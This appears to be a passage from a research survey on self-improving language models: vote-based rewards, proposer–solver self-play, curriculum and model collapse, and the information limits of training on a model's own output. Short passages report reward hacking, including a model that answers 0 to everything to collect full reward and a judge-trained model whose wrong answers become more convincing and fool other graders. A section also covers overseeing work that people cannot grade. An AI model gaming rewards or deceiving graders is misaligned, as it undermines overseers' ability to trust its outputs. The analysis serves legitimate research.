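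It is puzzling that voting helps at all, because *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward pushes a model toward its most likely answer to each question, right or wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the early gains by the fact that each training step adds up the weight changes from a batch of problems. The changes from right votes share a common direction, while those from wrong votes point in many directions and largely cancel.

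Their measurements support this. A problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted true labels. If each label is flipped at random with probability ε, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the correct one, so 30% wrong labels would shrink it to 40% of its size but leave its direction unchanged. Flipping the same number of labels by a shared rule based on response length ruined the update's direction.

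The collapse fits this explanation, since it occurs when the mistakes become alike. Shafayat and colleagues found that their model ended up giving nearly the same final answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water. It correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agreed, so they all earned the full reward.

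Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping early, but they needed a small set of questions with true answers to know when to stop. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, training with true answers also gave better final results than voting. Yang and colleagues describe a similar failure in SPELL, a system whose verifier learned from its own majority votes until it marked every answer correct. Its developers prevented this by also testing the verifier on questions with known answers. A little outside evidence thus seems to help a lot, although nobody has established how little is enough.

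Other rewards ignore the answer altogether. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups the steps of a reasoning trace by type, such as calculating or checking, and maps how the trace moves among the groups. The reward is higher when neighboring groups are closely linked and any group can be reached from any other in a few moves. On four mathematics tests, this raised a small model's average from 64.5% to 72.2%, compared with 71.7% for training with true answers. The half-point lead is too small to mean much, but it is striking that the reward comes close to true answers, since a completely wrong argument could have an ideal map. For the same reason, the reward is an obvious target for reward hacking in longer training.

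### From checkable problems to other work

Developers could make up for the lack of exact checks if training on mathematics and code also improved everything else. The evidence so far suggests that the gains partly transfer. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores outside mathematics for an ordinary model with 7 billion weights and a counterpart trained with verifiable rewards.

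| Test | Ordinary model | Trained with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions across many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 45.0% | 52.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.6% | 74.3% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Safety questions (SafetyBench) | 78.3% | 77.4% |

The only clear gain is on MMLU-Pro, where many questions require several steps of reasoning. The other scores barely changed. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but other studies had similar results. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than imitating written solutions did. They also cite work in which the learned reasoning helped much less with general questions than with questions whose answers can be checked.

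Better reasoning is therefore likely to help with an open-ended task to the extent that the task contains problems like those in training. A model that has learned to check its algebra may write a better engineering report, but this training doesn't teach it which report a reader would find useful. Many developers combine the two kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a system that did better with exact checks for closed problems and rubrics for open ones than with either alone.

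### Work that people cannot grade

All the judges described so far were calibrated against people or against problems that people had solved, but a superintelligence would produce work that experts could not grade unaided. Song and colleagues found that, with the verifier held fixed, checking helped less as the model writing the answers became stronger, because its remaining errors were harder to spot. Human graders would probably face the same problem as models improve and people do not.

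Training against such a grader could make things worse. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model was trained to satisfy a judge that had no reference answers. The model's wrong answers became more convincing, but its accuracy did not improve. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, and such answers may well fool people too.

One proposed remedy is to have models write their work in a form that a program can check. This is the most reliable option for mathematics and for software with a precise specification. However, nobody knows how to state a claim such as "this drug target is promising" (an example from Reddy M and Karmakar) as a theorem, so the method does not cover such claims.

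Another approach is to help human graders. A model can point out possible faults for a person to confirm, as DeepSeek's verifier did for its annotators. In debate, a method proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a person judges, on the theory that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. In a prover–verifier game, a model learns to write solutions that convince a weaker model, while the weaker model learns to tell sound solutions from misleading ones. Reddy M and Karmakar cite a 2024 experiment in which this made solutions easier for people to check. These methods all assume that a hard judgment can be broken down into easier ones, which is plausible for a proof but less so for a judgment that depends on years of experience.

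Reddy M and Karmakar want to replace human judgment with real outcomes, as Silver and Sutton do. In their proposal, a model writes its reasoning as claims with probabilities. A second model predicts how each claim will turn out and provides an immediate reward. The real results, when they arrive, correct the second model. So far the experiments have used only programs, which give results at once.

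Research is a harder case, because it can take years to learn whether an idea was good. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with reviewers' scores for soundness. Twelve leading models rated the proposals too favorably. Chen, Wang and Qu regard deciding which questions are worth asking as a separate problem that better verification does not solve.

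## Models that write and select their own training problems

A verifier is useful only if the model has problems to attempt, and a model that keeps improving needs a steady supply of harder ones. In proposer–solver self-play, language models act as both the proposer, which writes the problems, and the solver, which attempts them.

### Why a fixed problem set runs out

GRPO, the training method behind R1-Zero, teaches a model nothing from a problem when all its attempts are right or all are wrong. If the model solves the problem with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance of a mixture of right and wrong answers is

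1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Yu, Chen and Tan (2026), in *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit*, prove that the expected strength of the training signal is proportional to this chance, which peaks at p = 1/2. With eight attempts it works out as follows:

| Solve rate | Chance of a mixture |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 75% | 90% |
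| 98% | 15% |

As a model improves, more of its problems move toward the bottom of the table. More attempts help with the hard problems at the top, but the number needed grows in proportion to 1/p.

A proposer can replace these problems with new ones if its reward favors the right difficulty. A common reward is min(p, 1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts the solver gets right. This is 0.5 for a problem that the solver gets right half the time and 0.02 for one that it gets right 98% of the time. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder problems to keep earning a high reward.

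### Absolute Zero: running code as the judge

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model in both roles. Every problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might subtract the smallest number in a list from the largest, so that the list 4, 9, 1 gives 8. Hiding one of the three parts makes a problem:

- Deduction: given the program and the list, predict the output, 8.
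- Abduction: given the program and the output 8, find a list that produces it. Any such list counts.
- Induction: given a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, write a program that also works on pairs the solver has not seen.

Training repeats five steps:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier problems and writes a different program with an input. For induction, it writes new inputs for an existing program.
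2. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output becomes the answer key.
3. The solver attempts the problem several times. If it succeeds at a rate r, the proposer earns 1 − r, or nothing if r is 0 or 1.
4. Python checks the solver's answers, and each correct one earns a reward of 1.
5. Training updates the model on its work in both roles.

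Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example at the start, a function that returns its input unchanged. The table compares the resulting model with other models of 7 billion weights from the same Qwen2.5 family, trained on problems that people had selected.

| Model | Human-selected problems | Average on code tests | Average on math tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before self-play | none | 56.6 | 23.9 |
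| The same model after Absolute Zero | none | 61.6 | 39.1 |
| CodeR1, trained on code problems | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 |
| ORZ, trained on math problems | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 |

The model gained 15 points in mathematics even though it practiced only on programs. Absolute Zero also had the highest average across the two fields, 50.4 against ORZ's 48.6. But most of its competitors had trained in only one field, and several that trained on human math problems did better at mathematics, scoring up to 45.8.

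### R-Zero: a vote as the judge

Running a program cannot settle most questions, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a vote instead. It trained two copies of a base model in turn, one as the proposer and the other as the solver.

1. With the solver frozen, the proposer writes math questions, and the solver answers each one several times. If s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer earns min(s, 1 − s), minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.
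2. With the proposer frozen, it writes a large set of questions. The system keeps those with a middling level of agreement.
3. The solver trains on these questions, with its own most common answer as the answer key.

Suppose the solver answers a question ten times and gives 12 five times, 15 three times and 9 twice. Then s is 0.5, so the proposer earns the maximum reward, and 12 becomes the answer key whether or not it is right. But a badly posed question can also split the vote, so the proposer can earn the reward without writing a hard problem.

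Three rounds of R-Zero nevertheless raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, from 42.6 to 49.1 on seven math tests. Huang and colleagues also report that a version with 8 billion weights gained 3.81 points on general reasoning tests.

Absolute Zero favors harder problems than R-Zero, whose reward peaks at a solve rate of 50%. Absolute Zero's proposer earns 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one that it gets right four times. Chae, Alam and Rastogi changed Absolute Zero's reward to peak at 50% too, and final accuracy fell by 2% (*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, 2025). The precise target may matter little, because eight attempts have at least a 90% chance of including both right and wrong answers at any solve rate between 25% and 75%.

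### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" means that people supply no training problems or answers during self-play. *LongZero* (2026) distinguishes methods that replace human answers with votes or the model's confidence from methods that also need no human questions. Both kinds start from a model pretrained on a vast amount of human mathematics and code. People also choose the subject, write the prompts and build the checks.

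The gains from self-play depend heavily on the pretrained model. Absolute Zero added 5.7 points to the overall average of a Qwen coding model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 points at 7 billion and 13.2 points at 14 billion. It added only 3.2 points to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, while training that model on human math problems added 4.5. Chae and colleagues also found that, given many attempts at each problem, the Qwen models did at least as well before self-play as after it.

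The reported gains also depend on the starting model's measured score, which varies between papers. Three studies of R-Zero report scores of 87.8%, 72.6% and 63.5% for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same set of grade-school problems. R-Zero scored 85% to 92% on this test. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from learning to present answers in the form the test expects, which an untrained base model often fails to do.

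### Curriculum collapse

In *R-Diverse*, which reports the highest base score of the three papers, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds instead of three. The 4-billion-weight model's math average fell from 49.1 after round three to 42.9 after round five, almost back to its starting score. The 8-billion-weight model lost less, falling from a peak of 54.7 to 53.1.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to repetition that R-Zero's penalty does not detect. The penalty compares only the wording of questions in the current batch, so the proposer can reuse questions from earlier rounds or put the same calculation into a new story. A question about chickens and rabbits may need the same steps as one about cars and wheels. GPT-4o classified 71% of new questions as equivalent to earlier ones at first and 84% by the end, even as the penalty kept falling.

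Curriculum collapse occurs when self-generated problems narrow to a few kinds and learning stalls. Mishra (2026) measured it in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* by dividing existing contest problems into 128 groups by meaning. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 of these groups, while questions from R-Zero's trained proposer fell into only 65. One group contained 951 questions, nearly all of which asked for the smallest n that makes a polynomial such as xⁿ + … + x + 1 divisible by some other polynomial.

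In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. At 4 billion weights, the solver's average agreement with itself rose from 50% to 86%, so the typical problem had become too easy to pass R-Zero's own filter. Measures of repeated wording stayed flat. The share of the proposer's answers that were correct also fell, from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last.

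All three papers propose remedies. The scores in the table come from different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Source | Remedy | Weights | R-Zero | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Penalize similarity to all earlier questions, judged by the programs that would solve them | 4 billion | 49.1 at its best | 52.6 |
| Mishra | Pay a bonus for questions in rarely used groups | 4 billion | 79.6 | 81.0 |
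| Dineen and colleagues | Block a random 25% of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch | 8 billion | 39.4 | 43.8 |
| Dineen and colleagues | The same | 4 billion | 38.3 | 36.5 |

Blocking words works because the proposer cannot settle on a fixed template when some of the words it needs keep getting blocked. Dineen and colleagues compare this to the rules of a game, which limit the available moves. The smaller model apparently could not work around so many blocked words, though it reached 39.3 with only 15% blocked.

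Li and colleagues have the best evidence of lasting improvement, since their model was still improving in round five and its share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%. Mishra's comparison is harder to interpret. Mishra reports rerunning R-Zero under matched conditions, but five of the seven R-Zero scores match those in Li and colleagues' earlier paper to two decimal places.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes another remedy, R-Few, which adds a few human-written examples to the proposer's prompt. Mishra notes that the examples delay the plateau but steer the questions toward their own topics. In Mishra's results, R-Few with the larger of two pools of human examples averages 49.1 across the seven tests, slightly below R-Zero's 49.9.

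### Filtering and rewards

These remedies mostly change how the proposer earns its reward or writes its questions. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that which questions enter training matters more. In their main experiment, a model with 4 billion weights wrote short Python programs and learned to predict their output. A strict filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, any response in a readable format could enter.

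Pu and colleagues also varied the rewards. The solver was rewarded either for giving the true output or for agreeing with its other answers. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, as judged by either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. They repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operations, in which every valid program returns exactly one whole number. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the tiny language.

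| Filter | Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Its own claim | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

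In Python, training collapsed completely without the filter, while the choice of reward changed accuracy by only a few points. Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement soon gave the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. A solver rewarded for the true output failed because the training set filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was no dependable answer to learn.

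The tiny language rules out such programs, and the choice of reward mattered a great deal there. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement got much worse. So the filter matters more than the reward where problems can be ambiguous, as in Python and ordinary language, which suggests that developers should check problems before they check answers. The filter depends on running the programs, however, so these results aren't evidence that self-play can work without an outside check.

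A filter that lets through a few invalid programs does damage that test scores may not reveal. When 5% of the invalid programs got through, accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was 65.1% when 20% got through and 0.4% when 40% did. Surprisingly, letting 5% through did more harm when it began after 150 clean steps, leaving accuracy at 48% instead of 69% by step 500, so the results of single runs may vary a good deal.

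Even with the strict filter, the loop eventually ran short of problems, though later than it would have with a fixed problem set. The solver learned quickly from new problems for about 160 steps and more slowly from old ones until about step 440, then stopped improving. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were entering training. Pu and colleagues think the main obstacle was finding problems of the right difficulty for the solver.

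### Self-made tasks compared with human-made ones

A more demanding test is whether self-made tasks can replace human ones for an agent, a model that acts in an environment over many steps. AppWorld is a simulated set of applications that an agent operates by writing code, and its developers spent five months creating the data. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) tried to generate such tasks automatically.

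The difficulty is that a proposer often cannot tell from its first view of an environment what is possible there. Explorer-Zero's proposer therefore carries out each task before setting it:

1. It explores the environment and announces a task, such as moving an apple to a table.
2. It completes the task, and the system saves the final state as the answer key. It can also mark subtasks along the way, such as picking up the apple, and the system saves those states too.
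3. A set of rules removes tasks with repeated subtasks or with objects that the proposer never encountered.
4. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the written task. It earns 1 for reaching the final state, or else the share of subtasks it completed.

The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, and it includes bonuses for subtasks and for using different kinds of action. Because the proposer has already done each task, the solver never faces an impossible one. The model can learn from subtasks even when all eight attempts fail, because an attempt that completed two of three subtasks earns more than one that completed none.

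Liu and colleagues also tested the method in ALFWorld, a household described in text, and ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. They used models with 4 billion weights in these two environments and models with 30 billion weights for the results in the AppWorld column below.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero, adapted to these environments | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
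| Self-Challenging, a method whose proposer does not learn | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.67% |
| Reinforcement learning on all the human tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.65% |
| Explorer-Zero, then the human tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.20% |

On AppWorld, training on the self-made tasks came within three points of training on the full human set, and scores varied by about that much between repeated evaluations. The human tasks had a clearer lead in the other two environments.

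Training on both self-play and human tasks worked best in every environment, with a gain of almost 14 points over human tasks alone in ScienceWorld. But the combined model also trained for longer, with 200 steps of self-play before its 150 steps on human tasks. No comparison model spent the extra 200 steps on human tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the self-play tasks. Still, self-play is a way to use extra computation when no more human tasks are available.

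In separate experiments on AppWorld, a proposer that wrote tasks without exploring led to 29.5% success. Exploration raised this to 45.8%, and adding subtasks raised it to 59.67%. The subtasks helped most with the longest tasks, especially those that involved several applications. They also reduced the share of attempts that earned no reward from 39% to 22% by the end of training.

### Documents, tools and adjustable difficulty

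An outside source of information can also supply answers and new subject matter. SPICE, another self-play system, retrieves passages from a large collection of documents and has the model write questions that the passages answer. In Mishra's results, SPICE averaged 50.6 and R-Zero averaged 49.9. SPICE scored much higher only on the AIME 2025 exam (19.1% against 9.6%, or about three more questions). Most of its other scores were about the same as R-Zero's or slightly lower.

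Documents make training depend less on one model's stored knowledge, but they also reintroduce human writing. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search tool in a similar way. Its proposer writes questions that require different numbers of search steps, and it gets more reward for harder questions as the solver learns to answer the simple ones.

Models can generate the environment as well as the task. Liu and colleagues describe two systems that do this, GenEnv and SPADE, both of which adjust the difficulty to the solver. SPADE measures how much better the solver does with a hint than without one. This seems a sensible guide to difficulty, since a large difference suggests the task is possible but the solver has not yet learned to do it alone.

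*G-Zero* (2026) uses hints to extend self-play to open-ended questions. The proposer writes a question and a hint, and the solver answers the question with and without the hint. Training then makes the solver favor the kind of answer it gave with the hint. This needs no outside verifier, so nothing outside the model confirms that the hinted answer is better.

In another approach, Yu and colleagues' system LURE, the proposer learns only to choose a difficulty level. An ordinary program then builds the puzzle, so every puzzle has a definite answer. A harder logic puzzle can have a larger grid, and a harder question about an invented population can require more steps. The table shows results for a single model with 7 billion weights trained on all three kinds of task.

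| Task | Before training | R-Zero | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about an invented population | 25.0% | 50.8% | 65.8% |
| Following precise instructions | 63.0% | 57.9% | 61.2% |
| Logic puzzles | 11.6% | 14.2% | 16.9% |

LURE did better than R-Zero on all three, but the results do not isolate the effect of choosing the difficulty, because LURE also rewards partial progress. Its weakness is that people have to write the puzzle generators and define the difficulty scale, so the proposer can choose how hard a problem is but can't invent a new kind of problem.

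Posing useful problems seems to be a separate skill from solving them, and a stronger proposer does not necessarily produce a better solver. Dineen and colleagues trained a solver of 4 billion weights with a proposer of 8 billion, and the solver averaged 38.8, compared with 38.3 when the proposer was its own size. The larger proposer did not get better at solving problems itself, scoring 38.9 before training and 38.8 after.

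### Selecting and rewriting problems

After a proposer writes problems, other programs and models can improve the set. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, removes duplicates, cross-checks the tasks and orders them by difficulty before giving them to the solver. R-Few's filter picks medium-difficulty problems from human-written and model-written sets. The right selection changes as the solver improves, so an automatic filter has an advantage over a person who selects the problems once.

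To measure the value of a cleaned-up set, Dineen and colleagues took the last-round questions from R-Zero runs with 8-billion-weight models and had GPT-5-mini solve each one independently. They kept only the questions where its answer matched the existing one, which were 20–31% of each set, and trained a fresh 4-billion-weight model on them.

| Training set | Average on seven math tests |
|---|---|
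| None | 30.1 |
| Checked questions from ordinary R-Zero | 38.2 |
| Checked questions from R-Zero with blocked vocabulary | 41.3 |

The new model learned a good deal even from the narrow question set, and it learned more from the varied one. Some of this improvement was due to GPT-5-mini, however, because its knowledge determined which answers were kept.

The K2 Team could leave most of its synthetic pretraining text unchecked, but in reinforcement learning a wrong answer key rewards the wrong answer and penalizes the right one.

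Rewriting can salvage training problems that a filter would discard. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), a model with fixed weights repeatedly revises training tasks, and the current solver's results determine which revisions to keep. The method doesn't train a proposer, so it avoids the gradual narrowing of problems that comes from rewarding one. The rewriting model could still have fixed biases.

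It remains uncertain how much automatic selection improves on human selection, because none of these experiments had a model and an expert choose problems from the same pool. The closest comparison is between Absolute Zero, which used self-play, and models trained on human-selected problems. Absolute Zero did slightly better on code and worse on mathematics. But it also wrote its own problems, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better selection from the effect of new problems.

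## Information and degradation when models train on their own output

The loops described so far train a model partly or wholly on text it produced. A common objection is that this cannot work even in principle, because a model's output comes from its weights and so cannot contain anything the weights lack. A separate worry is that repeated training on model output makes models worse.

### What the data-processing inequality rules out

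The objection has a precise form in information theory. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits that B reveals about A. If C depends on A only through B, then

I(A; C) ≤ I(A; B)

Under the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about its original source. If a computer sharpens a blurred photograph of a license plate, the result may be easier to read, but it cannot reveal more about the number than the blurred photograph did.

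Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this to a model that trains on its own output. If X is what the model is trying to learn, P_t is its weights at round t, and no other information about X enters the loop, then

I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X)

so no number of rounds adds information about X. A model that has never seen the result of an election cannot find it out by writing a million essays and training on them. At best it can make a better guess from what it already knows.

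A model's answers can still improve without violating the inequality. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Training it to always give its most common answer raises its accuracy on that question to 100% without any new information, because the right answer was already the most common one. This process, called sharpening, raises the probability of answers the model could already give.

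The inequality is also of little use for mathematics. Information in this sense is a reduction in uncertainty, and the axioms leave no uncertainty about which theorems follow from them. A proof therefore contains zero bits of information for a reasoner with unlimited computation, and the inequality does not distinguish between a model that knows the proof and one that does not.

### Information from selection

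A verifier with outside knowledge breaks the assumption that nothing else about X enters the loop. Choosing one of N samples conveys at most log₂ N bits, so a person who picks the best of 1,024 samples adds at most 10 bits. Gwern uses this example in the essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*. A pass/fail check conveys at most one bit, and only when passes and failures are equally likely. If a share p of attempts passes, the average is

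−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

or 0.29 bits when 5% pass and 0.08 bits when 1% pass.

Checking final answers supplies far less information than pretraining text contains. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, so at one bit per attempt, checking its final answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. Its pretraining text would fill tens of terabytes. This fits with DeepSeek's finding that the method works only on a strong base model.

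Outside information can also come from a model's users. Gwern points out that people give models private documents and correct their mistakes, so text from an old model may contain facts found nowhere else.

But some useful verifiers add no information in this sense. A model that knew Lean's rules could in principle check every proof itself. AlphaZero was given only the rules of its games and still became superhuman at them.

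### Information from computation

A proof makes explicit what the axioms imply, and finding it can take centuries of work. A reader of the proof gets the result without repeating the search. Gwern makes the same point about a language model that learns chess from games played by Stockfish. A short search program could work out every move from the rules, given enough time. A model trained on the games can play well without that search, so it has stored the results of computation.

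Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, formalize this for a learner with limited computation. The learner describes its data X in two parts: a program P that captures the patterns, and the extra bits needed to pin down the data once the program is given. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, the best one minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. For this best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, the structure that the learner can extract. The second is its time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

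Both quantities depend on the time limit. A pseudorandom generator expands a short secret seed into a long sequence of bits. A learner with unlimited time could try every seed, so for that learner a million bits generated from a 256-bit seed contain only 256 bits of information. If standard cryptography is sound, no fast program can distinguish the sequence from coin flips, so for a learner with limited time it contains about a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The generator is a fixed computation that greatly increases the information for the time-limited learner, but all of the increase is randomness, and the epiplexity stays close to zero.

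The evidence that computation can also create learnable structure is mostly experimental. Finzi and colleagues used a row of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbors. Language models learned to take the starting row and predict the row after 48 updates.

| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
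| 15 | The model soon predicted the result almost perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

The three rules are equally short and take the same computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much for a model to learn. The order of the data can also matter. Models learned more structure from chess games when the final position came before the moves, although the games became harder to predict.

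This helps explain how AlphaZero's self-play could turn a short set of rules into megabytes of useful weights. But Finzi and colleagues prove only that some data has epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its length, which is far slower than in some natural data. They also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. A large collection of consistent but false proofs could presumably have high epiplexity, so a learner would still need a verifier.

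### Model collapse

The data processing inequality allows a model to keep all its information from round to round, but sampling and retraining usually lose some. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how these losses build up. In early model collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

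Even a bell curve degrades when it is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a bell curve with variance 1 and fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. We then draw 100 numbers from the new curve and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true mean, so the estimate is too low on average. With n numbers per sample, the expected fitted variance is (n − 1)/n = 0.99 times the variance of the previous curve. After t rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^t.

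| Rounds | Expected variance with 100 samples a round | With 1,000 samples a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

The center of the curve also drifts. After 100 rounds of 100 samples each, it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The expected variance stays at 1 only because the variance grows very large in a few runs while it shrinks in most. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that bias makes the collapse worse.

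Rare content disappears for a similar reason. A phrase that appears in one in a million sentences has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million sentences. A model that learns only from a sample that lacks the phrase cannot recover it. In reasoning data, the missing item might be an unusual method that solves a few hard problems.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights. They trained it on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text the previous one had generated. Later generations predicted real Wikipedia text less well and produced some sentences that the first model would almost never have written. Performance fell only slightly when each round's training set included a random 10% of the original text.

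### Keeping real data and filtering the rest

Collapse no longer occurs if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it, according to *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). The bell curve helps explain why. Suppose the variance stays at 1 and each round only has to estimate the mean. If every round's 100 samples replace the previous ones, each round adds 1/100 to the expected squared error, which grows without limit. If all the samples stay, those from round t make up only 1/t of the data and move the mean only 1/t as far. The total error is then

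(1/100) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which never exceeds 0.0165. But it never falls below 0.01 either, which is the error from the original 100 samples alone. Accumulating data limits the damage in this example without improving the estimate. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly reports that accumulating too much synthetic data can produce a worse model than training on real data alone.

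*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a large enough share of real data keeps training stable. Gwern argues that the collapse results do not apply to real language models, because nobody discards all the real data and trains on random samples. This argument is mostly right for pretraining but less convincing for self-play, where a pretrained model may train for many rounds without any human data.

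Filtering can steer a model as well as prevent collapse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a verifier that accepts or rejects samples according to how well they fit its own estimate. They prove that, for a simple statistical model, repeated retraining moves the model toward the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is true.

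A biased verifier can produce real early gains that later shrink or reverse. Suppose the true value is 10, the model starts at 8, and the verifier's estimate is 11. Retraining moves the model up through 10 toward 11, so its error falls from 2 to 0 and then rises toward 1. A model that started at 10.5 would end up worse than it began.

Yi and colleagues then trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, they retrained it on the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. The generator reached 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The verifier had learned from those 60,000 images, so much of the improvement came indirectly from real data. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

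*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (October 2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data did much better than unfiltered synthetic data and, in some settings, better than the full human-written dataset. In those settings, the verified data is "beyond human level" in sense (b), since it trains a better model.

### Pretraining on self-made text

Synthetic pretraining text often comes from a stronger model, which makes it hard to separate self-improvement from distillation. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford thesis, faced this problem in an early experiment, where GPT-4 wrote the text. A later one, called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, does without a stronger teacher:

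1. Pretrain a model on a fixed set of documents, and find pairs of documents on related subjects.
2. Train the model to write one document of each pair when given the other.
3. Have it write new documents from the original ones, and pretrain a new model on both.

According to Yang, this might help because ordinary pretraining treats each document separately and misses connections between them, such as those between a research paper and the code that implements it. The new text makes some of these connections explicit.

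Yang compared the method with repeating the real documents and with training on many more real documents, using the same number of training tokens for all three.

| | 3 billion weights, 200 billion tokens | 3 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 6 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text available (tokens) | 10 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| Synthetic text added (tokens) | 75 billion | 125 billion | 250 billion |
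| Average accuracy when repeating real text | 47.7% | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Gain from synthetic text (points) | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Gain from more real text (points) | 5.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Synthetic gain as a share of the real-text gain | 42% | 48% | 58% |
| Synthetic documents with factual errors | 15.1% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The same error check flagged 1.8% of real documents. In one real post, the writer complained that staff at a San Diego café could not make a good espresso, but a synthetic document based on that post called the baristas amazing. The model had no source of new information about the café, so the praise was made up.

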